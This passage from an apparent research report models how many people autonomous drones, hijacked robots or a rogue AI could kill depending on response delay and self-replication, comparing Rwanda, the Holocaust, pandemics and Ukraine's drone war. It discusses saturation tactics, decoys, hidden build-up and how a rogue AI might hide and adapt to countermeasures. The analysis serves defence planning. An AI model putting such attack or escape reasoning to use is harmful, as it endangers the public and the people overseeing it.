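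A drone with a ten-minute battery cannot wait outside a basement for days, which was a central objection from the commenter on Aguirre's post. Most people are indoors or in vehicles, even at rush hour, and explosions would warn the others. At a guessed speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a drone needs half an hour to get ten kilometres from its release point, and by then the alarm has spread by telephone. The attack would probably end within minutes, when the drones ran out of power.

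Russell later argued that a weapon does not need to be very reliable. One that works 80% of the time meets military standards, and an attacker worried about failure could send three. If failures were independent, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. That calculation is fair for faulty motors, but a closed window that stops one drone will probably stop the next two. The share of drones that kill someone therefore depends more on where people are and what protects them than on how well each drone works. Interception rates from real wars are better evidence about that share than the examples of chicken wire or the Blitz.

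### Power, range and upkeep

Batteries are the main limit on small drones. Turchin estimated that a cheap drone could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so something larger has to carry it close to its victims. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes and would need large cargo ships to carry them. Maas and colleagues doubted that the smallest drones could do much more than reconnaissance, because their power, range, processing and payload are limited.

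Turchin also considered longer-lasting drones. A small one with a fuel engine might fly 1,000 kilometres. One that recharged from sunlight might fly ten kilometres a day. It would take years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean, which is one reason he expected people on remote islands to survive. Neither kind was on sale, and both would cost more than the $10 drone in his budget unless engines and solar cells became far cheaper.

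Robots on the ground can carry bigger batteries, but they also need charging, and their joints, motors and wheels wear out. Turchin contrasts them with a smartphone, which has so few moving parts that it can run for years if someone keeps charging it. A robot army needs people or other robots to repair it and supply spare parts.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, says present AI systems are limited by their need for people to do physical work. It cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI must be self-sufficient before it can hold on to power, which is much the same condition that RAND's study of extinction set. Coefficient Giving lists self-repair and long periods of independent operation among the abilities a robot army would need, and leaves open when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance.

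This protection may not last. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. Coefficient Giving infers that robotics is held back by a shortage of training data, and that this shortage could ease quickly as companies deploy more robots and improve their simulations. People might also maintain the machines willingly. A state's soldiers would service their own machines, and some people have already tried to carry out what they believed were a chatbot's wishes.

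Upkeep matters little in a short attack, such as one that drones complete on a single battery charge. Robots that kill for weeks, however, need a working supply of power and parts.

### A simple model of the delay

An illustrative model shows how the toll depends on the response delay, *T*, in days. *N* is the number of attacking machines. Except for the figures borrowed from Aguirre, the values are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real attack.

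If the machines are single-use and the attacker launches them all at once, then

deaths = *pN*

where *p* is the chance that a machine kills one person. The delay does not appear in the formula. With Aguirre's 200,000 drones and *p* = 0.5, 100,000 people die. If nets, jammers and early warnings are already in place and reduce *p* to 0.05, the toll is 10,000. Troops who take eight hours to arrive, as in the invented city with the delivery robots, change neither number.

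With defences that good (*p* = 0.05), an attacker would have to build 20 million drones to kill a million people, more than twice the combined Ukrainian and Russian production targets for 2025.

The response delay matters again if the attacker cannot launch all the drones at once, for example because it has too few launch sites. Suppose the 200,000 drones come in ten equal daily waves, and half of them still kill one person each. Containing the attack after the third wave would limit the deaths to 30,000. Smaller waves are also easier to stop.

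Machines that survive their own attacks can kill repeatedly. If each kills *k* people a day on average, then

deaths = *kNT*

The 3,000 delivery robots together killed twelve people an hour, so *k* was a little under 0.1, or about one death per robot every ten days. With *k* = 0.1, a force of 100,000 robots would kill 10,000 people a day, which is 70,000 in a week, 300,000 in 30 days and a million in 100 days. Each day cut from the delay, at any stage of the response, would save 10,000 lives.

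Breakdowns reduce these figures considerably. If nobody repairs the robots and half of those still working fail every week, the force kills about 50,000 people in the first week and 96,000 in 30 days. The total never goes much above 101,000, even if no soldiers arrive. Stopping repairs can therefore prevent as many deaths as fighting the robots if soldiers would take a long time to arrive, but it makes almost no difference over a single day.

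The worst case is a force that builds more of itself while it attacks. If it starts with *N*<sub>0</sub> machines and doubles every *d* days, it has *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> machines on day *t*. Adding up the deaths from the start of the attack to day *T* gives

deaths = *kN*<sub>0</sub> (*d* / ln 2) (2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table uses *N*<sub>0</sub> = 10,000 and *k* = 0.1, so the killing begins at 1,000 people a day. Its last column gives the time needed to kill 4.1 billion people, about half of humanity.

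| Doubling time | Deaths in 30 days | Deaths in one year | Time to 1 million deaths | Time to 4.1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 30,000 | 365,000 | 1,000 days | About 11,000 years |
| 365 days | 31,000 | 527,000 | About 18 months | About 13 years |
| 30 days | 43,000 | 199 million | About 4½ months | About 16 months |

In the first month, the three forces are hard to tell apart by the number of people they kill. A government that counted only deaths might mistake the fastest-growing force for an ordinary, if terrible, attack. Russell similarly says that autonomous weapons in general could take a conflict from ten casualties to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. Counting new machines would give a better warning than counting deaths.

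With a 30-day doubling time, about half of all deaths by any late date occur in the month before it. Containing the force one month before its death toll reached 4.1 billion would save about two billion people, and three months before would save about 3.6 billion.

To stop the force growing, defenders have to destroy machines as fast as its factories replace them. That means destroying 2.3% of the force every day if it doubles in 30 days, and 0.19% if it doubles in a year. For the faster-growing force, this is about 230 machines a day at the start and nearly 16,000 a day after six months of unchecked growth. The slower-growing force would have about 14,000 machines by then, and would shrink if soldiers destroyed 30 a day. Bombing the factories would help more than shooting at the machines, because it would lengthen the doubling time.

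### How fast could robots multiply?

Most published estimates are close to the slower case. Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages of growth. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and finally machines build things at a very small physical scale. Davidson and Hadshar argue that in the robot stage, factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year.

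AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates that physical output would double roughly every year. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview, reports the same result from the same kind of table and says it holds even under heavy regulation. Because both use the same method, their agreement is weaker support than two separate measurements would be. The "race" ending of AI 2027 also assumes a doubling time of about a year.

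A doubling time of 30 days has some theoretical support. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, notes that factories can already double their equipment in a few weeks to a few months. They rarely keep this up because the number of workers grows far more slowly. If machines could do almost all the workers' jobs, the economy would follow what economists call an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital and growth does not slow for lack of labour. According to the post, such an economy would plausibly double every month or so. But each factory depends on its suppliers, as do the car factories cited in AI 2027, and the input-output tables were meant to capture that dependence.

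All of these estimates assume a peaceful economy in which AI can already do nearly all human work. An army at war with humanity would have to mine, refine and manufacture everything itself while people attacked its mines and power lines. If it attacked during Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, it would kill its own workforce. The doubling time for a force under attack would therefore probably be longer than a year, unless it had taken over a large industrial base intact.

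An army can grow faster than the economy for a while by converting existing factories. Ukraine's production target shows how far a country at war hopes to take this. But once the suitable factories have switched over, the army can grow only as fast as industry does.

If yearly doubling is about right, 10,000 robots are a poor way to kill half of humanity, because armed forces would have 13 years to respond. This may help explain why the AIs in AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do most of their killing with disease. A larger starting force would be far more dangerous. AI 2027 imagines production of a million robots a month, which would give 10 million in ten months. With the same *k* and yearly doubling, they would kill a million people on the first day and 4.1 billion in a little over three years.

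### What the model leaves out

The model keeps *k* constant, although people would flee, hide and fight back, and survivors would become harder to find as their number fell. By the time the fastest force in the table had killed 4.1 billion people, it would contain about 950 million machines. The formula does not account for where the metal and electricity for them would come from. The death toll in such a long attack would probably rise more slowly than the table shows.

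Other omissions make the estimates too low. The formulas count only people whom machines kill directly. A long attack would also stop hospitals, water plants and food deliveries, and in a poor or densely populated country the resulting deaths might outnumber the direct deaths. The model also assumes that machines kill at the full rate until the response delay ends on day *T*, and kill no one afterwards. Soldiers would stop the machines gradually, so fewer people would die while the force was being suppressed, and some would still die after most of it was out of action.

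The choice of *k* = 0.1 is the weakest part of this calculation. Nobody knows how many people a hijacked robot or an armed drone would kill per day if the population had been warned. Rates from past massacres give some idea of what is possible, but the killers were human. The 100,000 reusable robots would need 1,000 days to kill a million people if *k* were 0.01, and ten days if it were 1.

Finally, the delay in the model starts at the first attack, but an attacker may spend a long time building machines before then. A force of 10,000 machines that doubled every 30 days and stayed hidden for a year would number 46 million when it emerged, enough to kill 4.6 million people on its first day at the same *k*. One that doubled yearly would number 20,000 and kill 2,000 people that day. The larger force would be much harder to hide, because its mines, power stations and thousands of factories would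 all have to escape inspection.

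## How fast past mass killings and pandemics killed, and how fast help came

The model of deaths and delay required assumptions about how many people a machine kills in a day and how long a response takes. Real figures for both are available from past catastrophes.

The table compares three pandemics, two bombings and two genocides. It gives a range where published estimates disagree. A response counts as effective if it ended or sharply reduced the killing.

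| Event | Deaths | Share of the population | Duration | Average deaths a day | Time to an effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, from 1347 | 25–50 million | A third to 60% of Europe | About 5 years | 14,000–27,000 | None in time; the first quarantine law came in 1377 |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1–5.5% of the world | About 2 years | 23,000–137,000 | No vaccine; early closures helped some cities within weeks |
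| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 15–18 million | About 0.2% of the world | 2 years | 20,000–25,000 | 23 days to the first city lockdown, 343 to the start of public vaccination in Britain |
| Tokyo raid, 9–10 March 1945 | 84,000 to over 100,000 | About 2% of the city | One night | The whole toll | None; the fires burned out |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 70,000–140,000 by the end of 1945 | 27–40% of people in the city | Seconds for the explosion, months for the deaths | Tens of thousands on the first day | None |
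| Holocaust, peak of 1942 | 1.3–1.5 million | About half of the 2.8 million Jews killed in four camps and in shootings, 1942–1944 | About 100 days | 14,000–15,000 | None; Soviet troops reached Auschwitz 30 months after the peak began |
| Rwanda, April–July 1994 | 490,000–800,000 | 77–86% of the Tutsi | About 100 days | 5,000–8,000 | 11 weeks to a French deployment, over 14 to the rebels' victory |

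COVID-19 killed about as many people a day as the Black Death, but it killed one person in 500 worldwide, compared with at least one in three Europeans for the Black Death. Most of that difference arises because the world's population during COVID-19 was far larger than Europe's during the Black Death. Only the pandemics clearly pass Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, which is a million deaths across several world regions. At its peak, the Holocaust killed more than a million people, but in one part of Europe. None of the seven events averaged close to a million deaths a day.

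### Which genocide was faster?

Scholars have often called the Rwandan genocide the fastest of the twentieth century. The historian Gérard Prunier wrote that its daily killing rate was at least five times that of the Nazi death camps. Tammes (2022) points out in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* that it is unclear how Prunier reached that ratio.

Stone (2019), in *Quantifying the Holocaust*, tested the claim with railway records from Operation Reinhard, in which the Nazis murdered some 1.7 million Jews from German-occupied Poland, most of them in the gas chambers of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The Nazis destroyed nearly all their records of the massacre, but the historian Yitzhak Arad had compiled data on about 500 deportations from some 400 communities, including the date, number of victims and destination of each.

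According to the records, the killing accelerated suddenly after Hitler ordered it speeded up in July 1942. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* reports Stone's count of 1.47 million deaths in the 100 days from 27 July to 4 November, including about 301,000 people shot by death squads and 91,000 murdered at Auschwitz. The Los Angeles Times (2019) gives his lower figure of 1.32 million, of whom 292,000 were shot. Both totals work out at more than 14,000 deaths a day. Stone writes in The Conversation that the killing slowed only as the victims ran out.

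Stone compared his rate for 1942 with 8,000 deaths a day in Rwanda, which assumes that 800,000 people died there. That total may be too high for the genocide alone. Human Rights Watch notes that a UN expert's estimate of 800,000 included people who died of other causes. *Contested Counting* (McDoom 2020) puts the number of Tutsi killed at 491,000 to 522,000, which implies about 5,000 deaths a day, roughly a third of Stone's rate for 1942.

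Tammes objects that a daily count can be higher simply because the target group is larger. He instead calculated deaths per 1,000 person-months (one person-month is one person alive for one month). The rate was 396 for the Tutsi, and 223 for the Jews in Stone's data from August to October 1942. Rwanda's genocide was therefore faster relative to the size of the group it targeted, even though fewer people died each day.

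Both measures matter for a machine attack, because the daily count shows how many people a given number of killers can kill, and the mortality rate shows how soon a particular community would be wiped out. Killing on the worst days can also far exceed the average. Tammes quotes a textbook estimate that between 35,000 and 43,000 people died in Rwanda in less than six hours on 20 April 1994. That is about a week's killing at the average rate, and troops who arrived a day later would have been too late to prevent it.

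### Could 5,000 troops have stopped the genocide in Rwanda?

Rwanda is the case where scholars have argued most precisely about what a faster military response could have achieved. On 6 April 1994, somebody shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Within hours, extremists from the Hutu majority began killing moderate Hutu politicians and members of the Tutsi minority. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. Their governments told most of them to protect themselves, and the force shrank to about 450.

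Dallaire said that with more troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. Senior officers from several countries assessed his claim at a conference. *A Rwandan Retrospective*, a paper on the conference, gives a weaker version of the claim, in which 5,000 troops could have saved "thousands". From the officers' discussions, Feil (1998) concluded in *Preventing Genocide* that a modern force of 5,000, mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly altered the outcome.

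Dallaire's plan used five infantry battalions. Two would fly into Kigali, the capital, and secure it while specialists silenced the extremists' radio stations. A third would drive from Uganda down the eastern side of the country. The other two would move into the north-west and west, and the force would then spread south. Some officers wanted all the troops to arrive at once and stop every kind of violence, because soldiers could not reliably tell the genocide from the civil war around it. They still thought that about 5,000 troops would be enough.

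Rwanda had at least 7.5 million people, so each soldier would have had to cover about 1,500 of them. The plan could work only if most of the killers stopped without meeting a soldier. Feil argues that the leaders of the violence were still open to international influence in the first two weeks, and that seizing key points across the country would have changed their calculations. One officer who was in Rwanda in 1994 said the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that the world would not act. The officers generally agreed that after the last week of April only massive force would have worked.

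The political scientist Alan Kuperman was much more pessimistic in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*. He estimated that even if Western leaders had ordered an intervention as soon as they knew of a nationwide genocide in Rwanda, it would have come too late to save more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died.

His argument starts with the speed of the killing. Most Tutsi fled their homes in the first days and gathered in churches, schools and stadiums, where they could often hold off crowds armed with clubs and machetes. From about 13 April soldiers and police arrived with guns and grenades, and the defences collapsed. By 21 April perhaps 250,000 Tutsi were dead, half the eventual total.

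Kuperman estimates that President Clinton could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April. Early reports described a civil war that the Tutsi rebels were winning, and some suggested that the fighting was dying down. The coverage concentrated on Kigali, which held about 4% of the population. On 18 April the press was still reporting 20,000 deaths, about a tenth of the real number.

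The last step, transport, would have required flying a division-sized force of about 15,000 some 10,000 miles to Rwanda, a landlocked country with one large airport. The force's equipment weighed about 26,550 tons, so the airlift would have taken 33 days at an optimistic 800 tons a day. Loading, travel and other delays would have brought the total to about 40 days. Advance troops could have seized Kigali's airport after four days and policed the capital after two weeks, but large-scale killing in the countryside would have continued for another two or three weeks.

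| Intervention ordered about 20 April | Ground troops | Large-scale killing stops | Extra Tutsi saved | Share of 500,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | About 15,000 | 15–25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| South and west only, away from the civil war | About 6,000 | By 11 May, in that area | 100,000 | 20% |
| Aircraft only | None | No date | 75,000 | 15% |

The smaller ground force would have saved almost as many people as the larger one because it could have started sooner in the area where most Tutsi lived. Kuperman's estimate for aircraft alone is rougher than the other two because he simply assumed that aircraft would have prevented half of the deaths after late April.

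Feil describes an American airborne brigade that could fly about 450 miles from a base such as Entebbe in Uganda and establish itself within 24 hours. The brigade would first have had to reach Africa, which he estimates would have taken 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft. Kuperman estimates that a light brigade would need about a week from the order to its first significant operations, and several more days for the rest of its equipment to arrive. A brigade ordered in on 10 April, when Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops, could hardly have begun stopping massacres before 20 April.

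### What Des Forges disputed

Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch, who had written a long history of the genocide, argued in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000) that American officials knew enough by 8 April, two days after the killing started. They knew that extremists with a genocidal agenda had murdered the legitimate authorities and that the violence had spread beyond the capital. A CIA study three months earlier had predicted half a million deaths if violence broke out again. Des Forges also thought Kuperman had exaggerated how fast the killing spread.

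Kuperman answered that only one of the CIA study's three scenarios predicted mass killing on that scale, and that Des Forges herself had not raised the prospect of genocide in an article she published on 17 April. He added that, according to her own book, "hundreds of thousands" of Tutsi had been killed within two weeks, which supports his estimate of how fast the killing went.

Earlier recognition alone would have made little difference to Kuperman's estimate. If Clinton had ordered the same ground interventions on 8 April, and they had taken the same three to five weeks, they would have stopped the large-scale killing between 29 April and 13 May. By Kuperman's figures, about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, and half of them later died. Soldiers arriving then could have saved at most 150,000 people, compared with his estimate of 125,000 for the later order.

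Des Forges has a stronger argument about the soldiers already in Rwanda. More than 2,000 peacekeepers were there when the killing began, and about 1,000 French and Belgian troops flew in to rescue foreigners and then left. She wanted these soldiers to act at once and somebody to jam the radio stations that passed the organisers' orders to the population, neither of which required an airlift from America. She told Reason that Kuperman's calculations were "unrelated to reality", because the state was highly centralised and its leaders were sensitive to foreign pressure. She thought a fairly small force could have stopped the killing in the capital and deterred the killers elsewhere.

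Some evidence suggests that foreign pressure and peacekeepers deterred killings. Des Forges reports that the organisers twice halted attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a hotel in Kigali after angry telephone calls from foreign governments. Belgian military records describe peacekeepers who deterred killings when they were allowed to use their weapons. Human Rights Watch credits the peacekeepers with protecting thousands of people who would otherwise almost certainly have died.

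Kuperman replied that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the lightly armed rescue troops by five to one, and that massacres continued for three months despite repeated condemnation. He also thought that announcing an intervention might have led the killers to speed up, as militias did when the rebels approached.

Peacekeepers with permission to shoot would very probably have saved many more people in Kigali. It is much less certain that they would have stopped killers in distant villages, because the successes happened at places where foreigners were watching or had telephoned. Still, the two sides of this dispute agree more than it suggests. Kuperman thought that some 5,000 well-equipped troops would have had a good chance of averting the genocide if they had been in the country before it began. The same force would have been far less useful two weeks later. This is a strong reason to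 place response forces near the danger in advance.

Only part of this debate applies to attacks by machines. Transport would still be a problem, because soldiers sent against robots would also have to bring vehicles, fuel and equipment. But landing troops in the capital would deter only people who directed the robots and feared punishment, not robots following a malicious update.

### Fast spread and slow killing

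A pandemic can spread quickly and kill slowly, or the reverse. Victims of the Black Death usually died within about a week of falling ill, but the disease took several years to travel from the ports of Sicily to Russia. Towns far from the sea often heard about it months before it reached them. The warning helped little because nobody knew what caused plague or how it spread.

COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of those it infected, usually after several weeks, but it crossed the world within months. Deaths were therefore a late sign of how far it had spread. Suppose a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, and infections double every three days. The first death would mean that about 100 people had the virus three weeks earlier. A government that waited for that death before acting would face about 12,800 infections.

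The response to COVID-19 had stages that resemble those of a military response:

| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus | 11 |
| 13 January | Moderna and American government scientists settle the design of a vaccine | 13 |
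| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine in a trial | 76 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 314 |
| 8 December | Britain begins vaccinating the public | 343 |

Scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within two days of getting the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing vaccines took most of the next eleven months, and distributing them took longer still. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic killed about 4.5 million people in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021, so roughly 70% of the deaths in those two years came after vaccination had begun, while much of the world was still waiting for doses. Engineers might likewise need only days to find a way to disable hijacked robots, but months to get it to every machine.

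Slower measures can still save lives if they start early. In the autumn of 1918 St Louis closed its schools, theatres and churches about two days after reporting its first civilian cases of influenza. Philadelphia waited around two weeks and held a large parade in the meantime. Its weekly death rate peaked at about eight times that of St Louis. Neither city could stop the virus, but keeping people apart slowed its spread. Staying indoors might also save lives in an attack by some robots, as long as people had food and the robots could not get in.

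### How machines differ from earlier killers

A virus uses its victims' cells to copy itself, so each infection supplies the material for the next. Building robots takes metal, chips and electricity, so their number could not realistically double every three days. But an AI system could copy itself between computers faster than a virus passes between people, and a hijacker's update could reach every robot of one make on the same day. The number of robots under hostile control would then jump at once, but it could not exceed the number of that make already sold.

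A virus also cannot plan. It mutates by chance, and a new variant may escape immunity, but an intelligent attacker could deliberately wait until hospitals were full before attacking the power supply. Public health measures work partly because the pathogen cannot study them. People who recover from an infection usually gain some immunity, which slows its spread. The nearest equivalent for robots would be corrected software, and an intelligent attacker would try to prevent its installation.

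People who plan a genocide depend on others to carry it out. In Rwanda the organisers needed militias, local officials and neighbours who knew where Tutsi lived. Killers at the roadblocks had to check identity cards to tell who was Tutsi. Local leaders could delay the killing by refusing to take part. In the southern prefecture of Butare, a Tutsi prefect kept matters relatively calm until the government removed him on 18 April. An attacker using hijacked robots would not need the cooperation of local officials or neighbours. But most of the robots would have far less information about the people around them than human killers did, and could not improvise as well as a person.

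Rwanda also provides a rough check on the model's rate of 0.1 deaths per robot per day. Government forces numbered about 40,000 and the militias another 15,000 to 30,000. If they alone had killed 250,000 people in two weeks, each man would have killed about 0.3 people a day. Many civilians joined in, so the true average was lower, and 0.1 is at least plausible for human killers. But their victims had few weapons and had gathered in crowded buildings. A delivery robot would probably kill at a much lower rate, because people could escape it by climbing stairs.

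Of past mass killings, bombing most resembles an attack with single-use drones. About 280 American aircraft bombed Tokyo for less than three hours, and fires killed most of the victims. Over the next nine days, the bombers attacked Nagoya, Osaka, Kobe and then Nagoya again, until they had almost run out of incendiary bombs. Troops could do little for people already caught in the fires, so shelters, evacuation and firebreaks had to be ready before the aircraft arrived. Nagoya was first bombed two days after Tokyo, which left its people little time to learn from that raid.

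### Which case fits which attacker

The Tokyo raid is the best match for a short attack by a state or armed group using its own machines. The victims know quickly that they are under attack, the death toll depends on the number of weapons and the defences already in place, and the attacker has to resupply before it can attack again. A state that occupied territory and used machines to kill the inhabitants would be more like Nazi Germany in 1942. It would control the railways, the police and the flow of information, and rescuers would have to defeat its army first.

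The Rwandan genocide is the closest match for an attack by hijacked robots. The killers were already spread among their victims when it began, observers mistook the violence for something more familiar, and troops had to reach many places at once. Kuperman doubted that silencing the radio would have prevented the genocide, because the organisers had a separate military network and many of the killers needed no further encouragement. Similarly, cutting the link between a hijacker and the robots would not stop robots that had already stored their instructions. But unlike a government facing a militia, a manufacturer might be able to halt its whole fleet with one command.

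A rogue AI has no close historical match. Its spread would most resemble a pandemic, because copies could cross borders before anyone noticed harm, and countries would have to act together to remove them. It might behave more like the organisers of the Rwandan genocide, who generally avoided large massacres where foreign observers were present. If a rogue AI hid in this way, responders would not have the early deaths that eventually reveal even a slow-killing disease. It could also change its methods while they prepared a countermeasure. Moderna's two-day vaccine design worked because the virus had changed little between its sequencing by Chinese scientists and its spread to the trial volunteers.

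## What drone warfare shows about stopping massed machines

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides have launched far more drones than were used in any earlier war. Commanders there face an opponent that changes its methods whenever a countermeasure works, as an intelligent machine attacker might. The war has also produced interception rates, which the arguments about chicken wire and the Blitz lacked, but nearly all of them come from governments that want to look successful.

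### How many people drones kill

Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The Ukrainian Defence Ministry says it has video of every drone hit. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as the reviewers will accept.

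Some higher percentages count targets or strikes instead of casualties. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that drones strike around 90% of Russian targets, which include vehicles, command posts and other drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes above 95%.

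The September figure is about 1,100 soldiers a day. If all of them had died, that would be slightly more than the 900 deaths a day it would take to kill a million people in three years. Reaching that rate took an army of drone pilots supported by a national industry.

Hodunova's figures are also a rough check on Aguirre's assumption that half of all drones would kill someone. In about the first half of 2026, Ukrainian drones hit more than a million targets and killed or seriously wounded 193,500 soldiers, which is fewer than one for every five hits. The rate against people would be higher, because many of those drones were attacking equipment, but the count leaves out drones that missed, and including them would lower the rate.

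Long-range drones kill far fewer people per machine. Russia's largest attack, on 13 and 14 May 2026, involved 1,567 drones and 56 missiles and killed 24 people in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Even if drones caused all of those deaths, that is one death for about every 65 drones, and killing a million people at that rate would take about 65 million drones. However, Russia aims many of its drones at power stations and factories, and sirens send people to shelters. Drones that hunted people in a city without sirens would probably kill many more.

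### Record attacks and interception rates

In November 2023 Russia launched 75 Shahed drones at Ukraine, the largest drone attack of the war until then. Ukraine said it destroyed 74 of them (Kullab, 2023, *Russia launches largest drone attack since start of Ukraine invasion*). The Shahed is a propeller-driven drone of Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes. Three years later, Russia's Defence Ministry said it had stopped 1,441 Ukrainian drones in one night, up from the previous record of 1,336 a day earlier, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania lanza una ofensiva masiva con 1.450 drones* (2026).

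The Russian figures are not enough to calculate an interception rate. The ministry did not say how many drones Ukraine had launched, according to iDNES.cz in *Jeden z největších útoků. Na Rusko letělo 1200 dronů*.

Ukraine publishes both numbers. The table combines the Ukrainian counts reported by Kullab with those in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

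| Period | Attacking drones | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, November 2023 | Conventional Shaheds | 75 | 74 | 99% | 1 |
| October 2026 | All Shahed types | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% | 1,614 |
| 29 October–4 November 2026 | Smaller front-line attack drones | 7,947 | 7,225 | 91% | 722 |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 255 |
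| 22–28 November 2026 | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | About 785 | About 715 | 91% | About 70 |

The last column can include drones that crashed or missed. Still, a defence that stops nine drones in ten lets hundreds through when thousands arrive.

The interception rates are uncertain. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, estimated that Ukraine stopped 77% of jet-powered Shaheds in early October and about 74% between the 14th and 24th, as UNN reported in *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* (2026). Ukraine's figure for the whole month is 66%. ISW and Ukraine probably count different things, because if Russia launched similar numbers every day, both could be right only if Ukraine stopped just a third or so of the drones in the last week.

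### Saturation

Suppose forty crews defend a city with interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones. The attacking drones are within reach for twenty minutes, each crew needs ten minutes per attempt, and four in five attempts succeed.

If 50 drones arrive, the crews attack 40 of them in the first ten minutes and destroy 32. They can then send two interceptors after each of the remaining 18, and on average fewer than one gets through. If 100 arrive together, the crews destroy 32 in each of two ten-minute rounds, and 36 get through. If 500 arrive together, 436 get through, even though the crews perform just as well. If the attacker had spread the same 500 over ten nights, at 50 a night, only six or seven would have got through in total.

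Decoys and faster drones also leave defenders fewer attempts at each armed drone. If the drones cross the area in seven minutes, each crew has time for only one attempt, and 18 out of 50 get through even if the interceptors can catch them. If the attacker instead sends 50 slow drones with 50 unarmed decoys, and the crews cannot tell them apart, 36 get through, of which 18 are armed. A study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, found that Russian strikes now usually begin with many hundreds of drones and decoys (cited in Breaking Defense, 2026).

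Saturation depends on the ratio of attackers to defenders, which defenders can change. With 400 crews instead of 40, the imaginary city would again be unprotected against only six or seven drones, this time in an attack by 500. Ukraine seems to have done something similar. In October 2025, when Russia was launching 5,300 attack drones a month, close to 20% hit their targets, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). In May 2026 Russia launched nearly 7,500, and interception peaked at around 95%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Hits and interceptions are different measures, but the defence had clearly improved while the number of attackers grew.

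### What it costs to stop a drone

A typical Ukrainian interceptor drone costs about $2,300. Estimates for a conventional Shahed mostly lie between $20,000 and $50,000, so the defender spends roughly a tenth to a twentieth as much as the attacker if one interceptor is enough. If only half of the interceptors succeed, the cost per drone destroyed doubles to $4,600, still far less than the cost of a Shahed. These figures exclude radars and the crews' wages.

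The cost advantage shrinks or disappears against other drones. Fast interceptors for use against jet-powered drones cost an estimated $20,000 to $70,000 each, and an air-to-air missile from a fighter costs about $1 million, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. Destroying the 871 jet-powered drones that Ukraine stopped in one week of November would have cost at least $871 million with missiles, compared with $17 million to $61 million with one fast interceptor each. A basic Russian Molniya drone, used at the front, costs about $1,500, less than the typical interceptor.

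Costs matter most in a long campaign, when one side may run out of money or missiles. During a single night's attack, a city can use only the interceptors and crews it already has.

### How long Ukraine took to adapt

Russia began using Shahed drones in 2022, and monthly launches grew from about 400 to nearly 7,500 between mid-2024 and May 2026. Ukraine responded with mobile gun teams, jamming and then interceptor drones, which required training crews across the country. Ukraine took more than three and a half years to reach the 95% peak.

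Fedorov claimed that the interception rate doubled in the first four months of 2026 (Atlantic Council, 2026). If it doubled to about 95%, it started below 50%. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% hit rate of the previous October, unless many drones missed without being stopped. He may have been counting only one kind of defence.

Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds that fly at 500 km/h or more, too fast for most interceptors of the time. Conventional Shaheds fly at up to about 185 km/h. The launch figures below come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) and, for November, from UA.News.

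| Period | Jet-powered Shaheds launched | Ukraine's defence against them |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 180 | Early encounters |
| January–June 2026 | About 1,400 | Engineers work on faster interceptors |
| July 2026 | About 1,500 | Mostly fighters and missiles |
| August 2026 | More than 2,500 | First jet-powered interceptor enters service |
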